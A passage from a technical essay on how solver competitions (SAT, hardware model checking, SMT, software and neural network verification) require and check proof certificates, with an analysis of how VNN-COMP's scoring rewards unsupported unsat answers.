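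The competition tightened its proof requirement faster than its penalty for bad proofs. Under the rules of SAT Competition (2014), a solver faced disqualification for a wrong answer but not for a correct unsat answer with a bad proof. As late as 2023, a correct unsat answer with a bad proof simply counted as unsolved. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023) noted that the new checkers were not yet mature and announced that bad proofs would lead to disqualification the following year. For about a decade, then, developers lost points for a bug in their proof logging but were not disqualified for it.

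### Proofs that broke the standard

A clause with a single literal, such as c in the example, fixes the value of a variable. Solvers sometimes record that they have deleted such a clause but keep using the value. Under the DRAT standard, the checker should delete the clause too, but the usual checkers ignore these deletions.

Rebola-Pardo and Biere (2018), in *Two flavors of DRAT*, showed that a solver's proof can be correct under one reading and incorrect under the other. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken*, found that many competition proofs broke the standard because of spurious deletions. They could not tell whether solvers started writing these deletions before or after checkers started ignoring them.

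The unsat answers can be trusted, because a checker that keeps an extra clause still tests every step against the clauses it holds. The proof it accepts is valid, though slightly different from the one the solver wrote. The practical problem is that a second checker written from the published standard can reject proofs the competition has accepted. When a competition scores whatever one program accepts, developers will write for that program, so its behavior becomes the standard in practice, even where it departs from the published one.

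### LRAT and verified checkers

Because DRAT leaves so much to the checker, a fast checker is a fairly complicated program, and Fleury notes that researchers found bugs in an unverified one. LRAT is a format that removes the search by adding hints. Each line has a number and lists the earlier clauses the checker needs, in the order it needs them. For the six-clause formula, the proof becomes:

| Number | New clause | Hints |
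|---|---|---|
| 7 | ¬b | 4, 5 |
| 8 | c | 1, 2, 3 |
| 9 | empty clause | 7, 8, 6 |

To check line 8, the program sets c to false and reads the hinted clauses 1, 2 and 3. The first two each force a value, and the third is then false. If a hinted clause neither forces a value nor turns out false, the program rejects the proof. It never has to search the other clauses.

A program this simple can be formally verified. Biere lists three efforts from 2017 that produced verified checkers, in the proof assistants Coq, ACL2 and Isabelle. Van Gelder had considered it hopeless to verify checkers for the more compact proof formats. The solution was to split the work between two programs. An ordinary program reads the solver's proof and adds the missing hints, and a small verified program checks the result. Only the second program needs to be trusted. The competition still used this arrangement in 2026.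 According to its *Output Format*, solvers' proofs went first to one of three ordinary programs (dpr-trim, gratgen or veripb) and then to verified checkers.

Solvers can also supply the hints themselves. Fleury, Pollitt and Biere extended CaDiCaL, one of the leading solvers, to write hints during the search, and Fleury reports no loss of performance. The solver already tracks which clauses led to each conflict, much as Marabou already has its Farkas vectors. LRAT brings back the lists of earlier clauses that made resolution proofs unpopular in 2013, but developers no longer have to provide them because a separate program can fill them in.

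An alternative is to verify the solver itself, as Fleury did with IsaSAT. Biere observes that verified solvers usually have to be written from scratch and are slower than unverified ones. IsaSAT finished last of the 14 solvers in the 2024 Main track. For SAT, checking each answer has so far been much easier than verifying a competitive solver.

### Disk space, time and memory

In 2014 a few runs produced proofs that exceeded the 100 gigabytes of available local storage. The organisers responded by accepting a binary form of DRAT that takes about a third of the space.

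Checking time is a larger burden. In 2023, solvers had 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers had 45,000. If the checker still ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no incorrect proofs but 44 such timeouts: 2 with the checker GRAT, 17 with DPR-trim and 25 with VeriPB. For comparison, the winning solver had 153 accepted proofs.

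*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes typical checking time as roughly equal to solving time, and LRAT checking as much faster. It also raises the idea of a track that would rank solvers on solving and checking time combined. This would reward solvers whose proofs are easy to check, which currently get no extra credit as long as the checker finishes. A move to new computers in 2025 also caused memory problems. Developers had 30 gigabytes instead of the 128 they were used to, and the organisers saw checking problems on some big proofs.

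This overhead is not obviously lower than what researchers have measured for neural networks. Checking roughly doubles the total computing time, as it did for Marabou on handwritten digits. The SAT Competition shows that a community can accept this overhead if someone pays for the extra machine time and checking time doesn't count against the solver.

Checking can also run alongside the solver. *TACAS'26* (2026) reports that SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, does this for solvers that spread a series of related problems over many machines. The group also entered a version of its solver Mallob with real-time checking in the 2026 Parallel track. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that this version did significantly worse than the group's winning entry, which ran without such checking. The comparison overstates the effect of checking, though, because the checked version also used CaDiCaL internally,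 while the winner used Kissat, another leading solver.

### Techniques that DRAT expressed poorly

Some problems are easy to solve with methods other than clause learning, but those methods were hard to record. Heule and Biere name parity reasoning, counting arguments and symmetry breaking.

Parity reasoning deals with statements such as "exactly one of x and y is true". Suppose a formula contains this statement for x and y, for y and z, and for x and z. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, then $x + y$, $y + z$ and $x + z$ must all be odd. Their total is $2x + 2y + 2z$, which is even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With many variables, a solver can do this by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The same argument can be exponentially long when written as resolution steps.

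Counting arguments have the same difficulty. Suppose three pigeons have to go into two holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Let $p_{ij}$ be 1 if pigeon $i$ is in hole $j$. Each pigeon needs a place, and each hole has room for one:

$$p_{i1} + p_{i2} \ge 1 \;\text{ for each pigeon } i, \qquad p_{1j} + p_{2j} + p_{3j} \le 1 \;\text{ for each hole } j .$$

Adding the three inequalities on the left shows that the total is at least 3, and adding the two on the right shows that it is at most 2. This is a Farkas-style contradiction with every weight equal to 1. But a resolution proof must use clauses, and its length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

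Symmetry breaking uses the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver can consider only one ordering of them. As with ¬a ∨ ¬b earlier, this removes solutions but never the last one. DRAT can in principle express symmetry breaking and the other two methods, since it is much stronger than resolution, but Heule and Biere knew of no efficient way to do so in practice.

A developer who used one of these methods could switch it off or enter a track that did not require proofs. The competition results do not show how many developers switched a method off. In 2016, a solver built on the symmetry-breaking tool BreakID produced no proofs, so it entered only the No-Limits track, which did not require them. It won with 178 problems solved, against 162 for the runner-up, while only two problems separated the top three solvers in the Main track that year. The proof requirement had kept a clearly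 useful technique out of the Main track. It may not have been the only obstacle, however, since Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo remark that top solvers rarely exploited symmetry anyway.

The remedy was a different proof format, VeriPB, which works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, like those for the pigeons, instead of clauses. The organisers accepted it from 2023, along with DPR, another extension of DRAT. At first the checker was too slow. BreakID-Kissat, another symmetry-breaking solver, finished near the bottom of the Main track in 2023. The organisers then recalculated the ranking, counting every answer on which a checker had run out of time as solved. BreakID-Kissat rose to second place, and they gave it a special prize.

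The earlier method for symmetry proofs relied on very large integers. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking using Orders with Auxiliary Variables* has since replaced these with extra variables, which makes writing and checking the proofs faster by orders of magnitude. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) presents a new method for the tool satsuma that adds only clauses with one or two parts and produces compact proofs. On the 2025 competition problems, it improved CaDiCaL's score, which combines speed with the number of problems solved, by 22%.

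In 2026, satsuma combined with Kissat won the Main track, solving 276 problems. Symmetry breaking took ten years to go from winning a track without proofs to winning the one that requires them. That is a long time to go without a good technique, but researchers may well have worked harder on proofs for symmetry breaking because the Main track excluded solvers without them.

### The rules in 2026

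Every solver in the 2026 Main track had to provide proofs for its unsat answers within 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory. Entrants could choose among the three kinds of checker. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single incorrect proof disqualified a solver from all awards. AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers had their own categories, but the same rules applied to them.

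Solvers whose methods no certificate format supports yet can still enter an Experimental Track, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. To win an award there, a solver has to outperform top-three solvers from the Main track. This rule is sensible because it lets developers demonstrate a new idea before anyone has worked out how to certify it, but gives them little reason to enter just to avoid writing proofs.

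In the Parallel track, solvers that use many processor cores must provide solutions to satisfiable problems, but not proofs of unsatisfiability. The reason was originally at least partly technical. Philipp explains that in a parallel solver such as Plingeling, several copies change the formula in different ways and exchange clauses, and nobody could merge their separate proofs into one DRAT proof. He therefore extended the format to parallel DRAT for such solvers. At the 2026 SAT conference, SAtRes presented PalRUP, a format for writing and checking such proofs in parallel.

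### Did the rule spread proof logging?

Van Gelder wrote after the 2007 competition that most high-performance solvers could not produce a proof. Heule and Biere report that proof support became widespread after the 2013 requirement, and that about half the solvers in later competitions, including the strongest ones, could produce clausal proofs. This timing is consistent with the requirement having caused the increase.

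But in 2013 the organisers introduced the requirement together with a proof format that recorded deletions. This format made checking much faster, and developers could add it to a solver in an afternoon, so it might have spread without any rule. The optional tracks are some evidence against this, because Biere lists RUP among their formats from 2007 on. Developers therefore had an easy option for years, and most did not use it.

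Later figures for the Main track cannot settle the question, because the track excludes solvers without proofs. The Parallel track, which does not require proofs, is a better comparison. Researchers were still developing proof formats for its solvers in 2026, ten years after Philipp's. This is still weak evidence, because proofs were also harder to produce for parallel solvers.

Shared code probably helped many solvers meet the proof requirement. Of the 22 solvers that Codel and colleagues plot for the 2025 Main track, 18 have names suggesting that they are based on Kissat or CaDiCaL, both from Biere's group. Developers who started from either solver got proof logging with the code. In 2024, Heule and colleagues found open-source solvers in the No-Limits track that produced correct proofs, apparently without their developers noticing, and could have entered the Main track.

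Developers most likely added proofs because the requirement gave them a reason to and the format made it easy. If so, a requirement for neural network verifiers would work best once the components they share can write certificates. The obvious place to start is auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share.

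## Certificate rules in other solver competitions

The main competition for hardware verification copied the SAT Competition's certificate requirement in 2024. The competition for SMT, a richer kind of logic, has offered optional proof tracks on and off since 2005 but has never required proofs. The software verification competition also requires certificates, but uses a weaker kind of checking.

### Hardware model checking

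A hardware model checker decides whether a digital circuit can ever reach a bad state. The circuit consists of inputs, logic gates and latches, which each store one bit from one clock step to the next. If a bad state is reachable, the tool outputs a sequence of inputs that leads there, which anyone can check by simulation. Otherwise it outputs unsat, meaning that no run of any length reaches a bad state.

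*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the certificate for an unsat answer as a second circuit with a property that is easier to prove. For example, a three-bit counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and returns to 0 after 6. It never reaches 7, but a checker cannot confirm this one step at a time, because 5 satisfies the claim but is followed by 7. A certificate could supply the stronger property that the count is even. The checker then confirms that 0 is even, that each step from an even count leads to another even count, and that 7 is not even. Two more checks confirm that the second circuit starts and moves in step with the original. Each of the five checks is a SAT problem about at most one step, however long the circuit runs.

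The checker, Certifaiger, passes these problems to the SAT solver Kissat and accepts its answers without verifying them, much as APTPchecker does with Gurobi. This gap is easier to close because Kissat can produce proofs of its answers.

In 2024, every tool in the bit-level track, where circuits are made of single gates, had to supply certificates for both kinds of answer. If a certificate failed, the problem counted as unsolved. The time limit per problem was one hour for the tools and ten hours for the checker.

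The organisers fuzzed the tools before the competition, and at first every tool produced invalid certificates. The organisers sent the developers small failing circuits, and most tools later passed thousands of tests. Developers told the organisers that writing a correct model checker took far more effort than adding certificates.

In the competition, 44 of 1,536 certificates were invalid. The tool-by-tool results from HWMCC (2024) show that 23 of these were counterexamples and 21 were certificates for unsat answers, about 2% of the unsat total. No other tool contradicted any of those 21 answers, so the answers may have been correct even though their certificates were invalid. Other tools contradicted eight sat answers from one entrant, supercar, but simulating the counterexamples was enough to catch those. The certificate requirement probably helped most during the earlier fuzzing, because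 a checker can expose a bug on a random circuit even when nobody knows the correct answer.

Writing certificates did not measurably slow the tools down. A typical unsat certificate had 1.74 times as many gates, inputs and latches as the original circuit. Checking all the certificates added 34% to the running time of the winner, ric3, 66% to that of the runner-up, and less than 20% for five of the nine tools. These checking times depend partly on the solver used, Kissat. When Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) ran some of the same checks with an older solver, MiniSat, two checks took more than 10 hours each for a circuit that ric3 had verified in 823 seconds.

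The most visible loss from the certificate requirement was abc, an industrial-strength tool that had dominated the bit-level track since 2008 but writes no certificates for unsat answers. It was still a strong tool, though no longer the strongest. Froleyks and colleagues compared ric3 with the version of abc that won in 2020. Within an hour per problem, ric3 solved 242 of the 2024 problems and had its certificates checked, while abc solved 227 without certificates. On the 2020 problems, ric3 solved 296 and abc solved 261. The comparison slightly favours ric3, since abc's version was four years older. The organisers ran abc again in 2025, outside the ranking. According to Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, it solved 255 of 330 problems, as many as the third-placed tool. None of its 167 unsat answers had a certificate.

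The requirement's effect on participation is less clear. The 2024 competition had a record nine entrants, up from three in 2020, and Froleyks and colleagues credit the requirement with levelling the playing field. But there had been no competition for four years, and three of the nine entrants were versions of one tool. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) counts only eight as competing. The number fell to six in 2025, when the rules allowed only one version of each tool (HWMCC, 2025), which is enough to explain the drop. Invalid certificates for unsat answers also became rarer, at 9 of 992.

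The organisers have extended the requirement only to tracks where the available tools can support it. In 2025 they still accepted unsat answers without certificates in the word-level tracks, where circuits operate on whole numbers and arrays, and in a new track for liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. Preiner and colleagues list mandatory certificates for the word-level tracks as a plan for a later edition. Checking them would require a trustworthy SMT solver, and proofs have been much more difficult in SMT.

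### SMT and the argument over a proof format

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with numbers, arrays, text strings and other data. An SMT formula can combine, for example, the constraints that x and y are whole numbers, that x + y is greater than 3, and that position x of an array holds y. In 2023, the field's benchmark library covered 83 combinations of such features, called logics.

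In 2005, the annual competition SMT-COMP recognised solvers that produced proofs but gave no other award for proofs. It tried again in 2022 with an unranked proof exhibition, in which each team used its own proof format and checker. The rules allowed a checker to report a proof as "holey", meaning that it was correct except for some unchecked steps.

Four solvers took part in 2022 and four in 2023, while the main track had 22 each year. The slides *SMT-COMP 2022* (Barbosa, Hoenicke and Bobot, 2022) show that the formats had little in common. The solver cvc5 used two formats, its own internal one and LFSC. Another team used Alethe, and OpenSMT combined DRAT proofs with a custom format for each theory.

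The solvers' developers had already argued about a common format. In the mailing-list discussion *Proof Validation Track for SMT-COMP*, Hoenicke (2021) proposed a very small set of basic rules into which every solver would translate its reasoning. The checker would be simple, but proofs would be tedious to write. Showing that "a or b" equals "b or a" would take eight axioms and seven resolution steps. Tjark Weber replied that a checker could easily ignore the order of the parts, while many solvers would struggle to keep track of it. Hans-Jörg Schurr had given up after spending two weeks trying to stop the solver veriT from treating "a = b" and "b = a" as the same formula.

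Simon Cruanes wanted the format to be easy for solvers to write, since that ease was why DRAT had spread. Hoenicke objected that a checker for such a format would need many of the same components as a solver, and that developers might reuse the code and give both programs the same bugs. He also expected a format with convenient high-level steps to end up including every solver's rules. François Bobot, however, thought the complicated parts of a checker could be formally verified. Haniel Barbosa suggested one format with both coarse and fine steps, plus a tool to expand the coarse ones, much as SAT researchers add hints to DRAT.

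Several developers also doubted that most solvers could produce complete proofs, especially with techniques such as symmetry breaking. Hoenicke therefore accepted unchecked steps as a compromise, but saw that they would make scoring meaningless. One solver could leave hundreds of trivial steps unexplained, while another could go from the input to the contradiction in a single unexplained step. Counting unexplained steps would favour the second solver, even though its proof is worthless.

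The exhibition ended in 2024. In *SMT-COMP 2024*, Bromberger (2024) gave three reasons: the organisers had found no way to make it a real competition without creating unmanageable work for themselves or the participants, they still had two years of data to evaluate, and the new computers would have severely limited the size of proofs. The 2023 runs alone had taken 18 days and produced 830 gigabytes.

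*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out the rules for five tracks, none of which involves proofs. An unsat answer counts as correct if it matches the known answer, and normally also if the answer is unknown. When two solvers that made no errors on problems with known answers disagree about a problem whose answer is unknown, the organisers drop that problem from the main track's results. A false unsat answer therefore earns full credit if no other solver can handle the problem.

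*SMT-COMP 2023* (Bromberger, Hoenicke and Bobot, 2023) lists ten SMT solvers with soundness problems and 300 benchmarks on which solvers disagreed. The organisers settled the disagreements by hand, and the developers confirmed the errors. Some of these may have been false sat answers, and one was only a printing error. Frequent errors evidently don't always lead a field to adopt certificates.

Developers have since made progress on proof production. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* reports that solvers used to have to turn off many crucial techniques to produce proofs, and that a new design lets cvc5 produce proofs while using more of them, with acceptable overhead. But researchers are still inventing proof formats. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) adds another, with a checker for two SMT logics.

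### Software verification

The idea of a hardware model checking competition arose in a debate at the 2nd Alpine Verification Meeting in 2006. Armin Biere and Daniel Kröning argued for gate-level circuits because their meaning is simple and clear. Dirk Beyer preferred programs in C, and the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) began in 2012.

SV-COMP calls its certificates witnesses. A witness for a correct program typically contains facts that hold every time a loop starts, such as "n is even". Programs called validators then use these facts to try to confirm the verifier's result. The rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* count a result as correct only if at least one validator confirms it. Since 2021, unconfirmed results have scored nothing wherever validation applies.

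This is a real requirement, but the checking differs from LRAT's. A validator has to handle C, including pointers and overflow, so it is unlikely to be a small program. It gets 90 seconds to confirm a bug and 900 seconds to confirm that a program is correct. The verifier itself gets 900 seconds, so the organisers evidently expect the validator to redo much of the verifier's work. Accepting the verdict of any one validator protects verifiers from a validator that is too weak, but a bug in any validator can then let a false result through.

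Teams still enter despite the requirement. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports 62 verifiers and 18 validators, the most so far, although active teams supported only 35 of the verifiers. The organisers exempt some categories from the requirement and extend it to others as the witness format expands. SV-COMP (2026) made validation optional for a new kind of witness for multi-threaded programs and termination, and announced that this validation would become mandatory in 2027.

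### Separate categories for certified answers

The Termination Competition, for tools that prove that programs eventually stop, has certified categories alongside its ordinary ones. Under the rules in Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2024* (2024), tools give an answer followed by a proof, which can be human-readable text or CPF, a format for automatic checkers. Only machine-checked proofs count in the certified categories, and the usual checker, CeTA, comes from a formal proof in Isabelle. A category runs only if it has at least two participants and 40 problems, so a certified category can disappear if developers lose interest.

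The Pseudo-Boolean Competition also has separate certified tracks. Its problems use the same kind of inequalities over 0-or-1 variables as VeriPB proofs, so solvers have little to translate.

Separate categories for certified results let developers enter a new method before they can certify it and leave the ordinary ranking intact, but few developers may choose to produce certificates. Froleyks and colleagues report that the evaluations for quantified Boolean formulas, an extension of SAT, once had a track for solving and certifying, but only a few solvers could produce certificates. Organizers of the competition for MaxSAT, where solvers satisfy as many clauses as possible, first asked for proofs in 2024.

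### Conditions for a working requirement

The table compares the fields on the features that seem to matter most.

| | Certificates for unsat answers | Solving methods | Format | Checker | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Required in the Main track | Mostly clause learning | A few accepted formats | Small and formally verified | Clauses |
| Hardware, bit level | Required since 2024 | Several, all able to supply a stronger property | One | Certifaiger, relying on Kissat | Gates and latches |
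| SMT | Optional at most | Many | Several rivals | One per format | Dozens of logics |
| Software | Required in most categories | Many | One, still growing | Any of 18 validators | C and Java programs |
| Neural networks | Not required | Mostly branch and bound | Several rivals | One per format | ReLU networks to transformers |

Requiring certificates is easier when one algorithm dominates, but this does not appear to be necessary. Hardware model checkers use several algorithms, and they can share a certificate format because each can end by stating a property that every step preserves. An agreed format seems more important. Researchers had revised the hardware format in a series of papers before the organisers required it, while SMT developers were still debating the basic design a year before their exhibition. A simple input language makes both the format and the checker easier to build.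 SV-COMP works without a simple input language by accepting large, unverified checkers.

Most of these features occur together, so a handful of competitions is too few to tell which of them makes a certificate requirement succeed. The SAT and hardware competitions, for example, both have simple input, an agreed format and a fast checker. They are also not independent cases, since Biere helped to build both. And organisers presumably impose a requirement when they expect it to succeed, so there are few failed requirements to learn from.

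The word-level part of the hardware competition is the closest thing to a control group, because it has the same organisers but does not require certificates for unsat answers. Between 2024 and 2025, each of its two tracks lost one competing entry, while the bit-level safety track lost two. These numbers are too small to reveal any effect. The hardware results show that a certificate requirement need not drive entrants away or make the winner slow, but we cannot infer from them how likely one is to succeed for neural networks.

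### How neural network verification compares

Most leading neural network verifiers use branch and bound, so a tree of cases is a natural common form for their certificates, much as a preserved property is for hardware. To include verifiers that split the input region instead of the neurons, the format would need to allow both kinds of split. Marabou's tree could accommodate this more easily than APTP.

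Neural network verifiers have no agreed certificate format yet, and SMT developers were divided over a similar choice. Marabou's Farkas vectors are easier to check, while APTP certificates are easier for the verifier to produce. A program could expand APTP certificates into Farkas vectors, as Barbosa wanted for SMT proofs, but nobody has shown that it would be fast enough.

Rounding causes a problem for neural network certificates that the other fields mostly don't have. A SAT solver and its checker work with the same true and false values, so the checker accepts any valid step that the solver records correctly. A neural network verifier's certificate can fail the check because of rounding. In the Marabou experiment, 14% of the certificates for unsat answers failed the check, compared with 2% in the 2024 hardware competition. Developers in the hardware competition could fix their bugs after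 fuzzing, but even a neural network verifier without bugs will still have rounding errors.

A verifier that hands whole problems to a commercial solver such as Gurobi depends on the solver's company to record its steps, whereas the developers of a hardware model checker can add certificates to their own code. Such a verifier could be shut out, as abc was, even if its developers were willing to do the work.

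The variety of layers makes the field look more like SMT. Each new activation function may need its own rule in the checker, just as each theory does, and a format that keeps absorbing rules could end up as the mess that Hoenicke feared. The hardware organisers avoided this by translating their word-level problems into gates and requiring certificates only for the translated versions. The same trick works for some layers. Max pooling reduces to ReLUs, because

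$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b),$$

and so does a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. It does not work for tanh or for the attention layers of a transformer, because a network built from finitely many ReLUs is piecewise linear and can only approximate them.

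## The neural network verification competition: rules, scores and incentives

VNN-COMP already requires a verifier that answers sat to submit its counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. An unsat answer needs no evidence and stands unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe this as placing the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance.

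A correct answer, sat or unsat, earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores 0. The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points there, so the best tool gets 100 and every benchmark counts equally, whether it has 12 instances or 1,080. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. Of its 3,164 correct answers, 1,982 (about 63%) were unsat and needed no supporting evidence.

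Two scoring details matter for certificates. Speed has earned no bonus since 2025, so a tool loses points for extra running time only if it exceeds the time limit. α,β-CROWN proves many of the ACAS Xu claims in about two seconds, and the limit there is 116 seconds, so it could spend a long time writing certificates without losing points. Also, a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. This floor is in the results tables but not in the written scoring rule. In 2026, Agate had −97,530 points on safeNLP and a score of 0.

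### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Even the evidence for sat answers can be unreliable, because some counterexamples work on one machine but not on another. A network's output comes from very long sums, and different machines may add the terms in a different order and round differently. If two classes have almost the same score, these differences can change which class the network predicts.

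The organisers had not run into this in earlier years. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, gave it as the reason for publishing both exact and tolerant results. α,β-CROWN won under both, but NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

For 2026 they wrote a more careful rule. They run every counterexample with the same version of the same software, on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics processor, and there are three possible outcomes:

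| Submitted input | Network's output | Tool that answered sat | Tools that answered unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the allowed region | Breaks the property exactly | +10 | −150 |
| Exactly within the allowed region | Breaks it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | +10 | No penalty |
| Anything else | | −150 | No penalty |

A tolerance can change the property being checked. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 0.5, and the largest output the network can produce is 0.49995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the network appears to violate it. Penalizing a verifier for proving the original property would be unfair. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise and note that borderline inputs can still change category because the reference run also rounds.

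This rule still lets two tools give opposite answers to the same instance and both earn 10 points. A certificate checked in exact arithmetic would at least show whether the ideal network has a counterexample.

### When an unsupported unsat answer pays

Suppose a verifier is about to run out of time and has neither a proof nor a counterexample. If it answers "unknown", it scores 0. If it answers unsat, and $p$ is the chance that another tool refutes it, it can expect

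$$10(1-p) - 150p = 10 - 160p$$

points. This is positive whenever $p$ is below 1/16, or 6.25%.

The chance of a refutation can be much smaller than the chance that the answer is false. If a counterexample exists with probability $f$, and other tools would find it with probability $r$, the chance of a refutation is $p = fr$. With $r = 0.2$, answering unsat raises the expected score unless $f$ is above 31%. If $r$ is below 1/16, it raises the expected score even when the answer is certain to be false ($f = 1$).

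In the 2026 competition, a program that printed "unsat" for every instance without opening the network file would have scored about 475 in total and placed 12th of 14, ahead of SobolBox and Agate. On four benchmarks in the main track (ViT, YOLO, nn4sys and VGGNet16), no tool found a counterexample, so the program would have scored 100 on each. On LinearizeNN, which had one counterexample among 60 instances, it would have scored 73. On nearly all the others, its score would have been far below zero, but the floor would have raised it to zero.

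A better program would run an attack first and answer unsat whenever the attack failed. The baseline tool SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent, and on safeNLP and several other benchmarks this found every counterexample that any tool found. With SuperSimple's attack, the program would have scored roughly 1,400 and come fifth without proving anything. (This assumes that different tools mostly found the same counterexamples.)

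Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, would probably have scored higher by guessing unsat on the 208 main-track instances it left unanswered. Other tools rarely found a counterexample where α,β-CROWN had not, so most of those guesses would have earned 10 points each.

α,β-CROWN left them blank, which is good evidence that its developers don't guess. Most entrants publish their code and want other researchers to use it, so they would be embarrassed to be caught guessing. The more realistic danger is an honest mistake. Developers improve their tools by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. If a change makes the verifier unsound on instances where no rival can find a counterexample, the score goes up and the developers have no reason to suspect an error.

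Unsupported answers also affect other tools' scores, because scores on each benchmark are scaled relative to the best tool's. ACT's 200 unsat answers on ViT reduced α,β-CROWN's score there from 100 to 61.5. In 2025, NNV's disputed proofs on CIFAR-100 similarly reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 67.9.

### SobolBox's results

SobolBox comes closest to testing these incentives, because it samples inputs and its developer calls its unsat answers unsound. In 2025 it received credit for 1,122 unsat answers and was penalized for 55 errors. Even if all 55 were false unsat answers, 4.7% of its unsat answers were refuted, which is below the break-even point of 6.25%. Under the small tolerance, it had 740 credited unsat answers and 437 errors, and the same calculation gives 37%.

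Some of the errors were probably sat answers without a valid counterexample, which the organisers also count as errors, rather than false unsat answers. SobolBox had 33 of its errors on SAT ReLU, where half of the 100 formulas are unsatisfiable, and it received no credit for any unsat answer there. If it had answered unsat on 33 satisfiable formulas, it would surely have done so on some of the unsatisfiable ones too, so these 33 errors were most likely sat answers with faulty counterexamples.

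All 382 errors that the tolerance added were unsat answers on safeNLP. Under exact checking, α,β-CROWN received credit for all of its 1,080 instances, 433 as unsat and 647 as sat. SobolBox received credit for 795 unsat answers. The two tools therefore gave opposite answers on at least 362 instances, and both earned 10 points for each. The exact rule of 2026 would also have accepted SobolBox's answers, because only an exact violation counts against an unsat answer.

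With the tolerance applied, SobolBox's safeNLP score fell from 6,950 points to −54,170, but its total score fell only from 593 to 529 because of the floor. Without the floor, the total would have been about −458. If SobolBox had answered "unknown" every time it answered unsat, its total would have been no more than about 220. Its unsat answers therefore more than doubled its total, even though more than a third of them counted as wrong under the tolerance.

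The penalty can also be harsh. In 2026 SobolBox made only two errors, both on cGAN, where it got the other 19 of 21 instances right. It earned 190 points for the correct answers and lost 300 for the errors, so its score there was 0 instead of 95. By contrast, Kaulen and colleagues' results for 2025 show a loss of 64 points for 382 additional errors on safeNLP. The effect of an error depends mainly on how many correct answers the tool has on the same benchmark to offset it.

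SobolBox gave far fewer unsat answers in 2026. It received credit for 204, none of them on safeNLP. The penalties may have encouraged its developer to be more careful, but the search method and the benchmarks had also changed. SobolBox still received credit for nine unsat answers on cGAN, one more than α,β-CROWN, vibecheck or PyRAT could prove.

### What tool builders would pay and gain

The current rules don't reward certificates. Developers who add them do extra work and risk a few timeouts, while most of the benefit goes to people who use the results. This probably explains why competition entries don't come with certificates, even though researchers have already added them to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

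The largest burden of requiring certificates would probably be programming time. The time limits leave room for a slowdown on easy instances, but on the hardest ones any slowdown loses points. Entrants would also have to drop some methods, such as the probabilistic mode of NNV and its Python successor n2v, because no certificate of the kind discussed here could support that mode's answers.

A certificate requirement may be harder for new entrants than for established teams. Six of the 13 tools in 2026 had not competed the year before, and some were unfinished. A bug in Agate spoiled its counterexamples, which are just lists of numbers. Certificates are much more complicated, and a small team could easily lose all its unsat answers to a similar bug. Shared code such as auto_LiRPA, which SuperSimple also uses, would help if it could write certificates.

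In return, developers would find their own mistakes sooner. A rejected certificate identifies a particular case that the verifier failed to justify, whereas a wrong answer in the results table doesn't show where the error occurred. A verifier that finished early could also run the checker itself and answer "unknown" if the certificate failed. Replacing a false unsat answer in this way avoids a 150-point penalty, equal to the points earned for 15 correct answers.

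Certificates would be especially useful for PyRAT, which came third in 2026 with 1,586 unsat answers. PyRAT is closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect its code. Its developers say it accounts for rounding errors, but in 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors and entered the competition on a machine with a graphics processor. With certificates, anyone could check PyRAT's answers while its code stayed private. Certificates would also help a company that wanted to sell a verifier without publishing its code.

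The organisers would have to pay for checking. They run every tool on rented Amazon machines, and Ladner and colleagues already describe the expense as high. In 2026 the 13 tools together received credit for 13,202 unsat answers in the main track. At 100 seconds each, checking them all would take about 370 hours. Running the tools takes up to 1,700 hours if they use all the time allowed, so checking would add a noticeable but not prohibitive expense. Some certificates would take much longer than 100 seconds. The organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026 so that entrants can test on their own machines. If it included a checker, teams could find rejected certificates before the competition.

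Most of the people who would write such a rule would also have to follow it. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors are on competing teams, which should make them realistic about the workload but perhaps slow to impose it. Three have also worked on certificates. ThanhVu Nguyen helped create APTP, the format that lists only the splits, and also works on NeuralSAT. Tobias Ladner and Haoze Wu helped design certificates for simplified networks, with proof trees from Marabou. This expertise is useful, but it is also a good reason to let all participants decide on the format. They already vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track.

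### What vibecheck adds

Vibecheck, the verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built with Claude Code, finished its first competition only 65 points behind α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,108 instances with no recorded errors and placed first on SoundnessBench.

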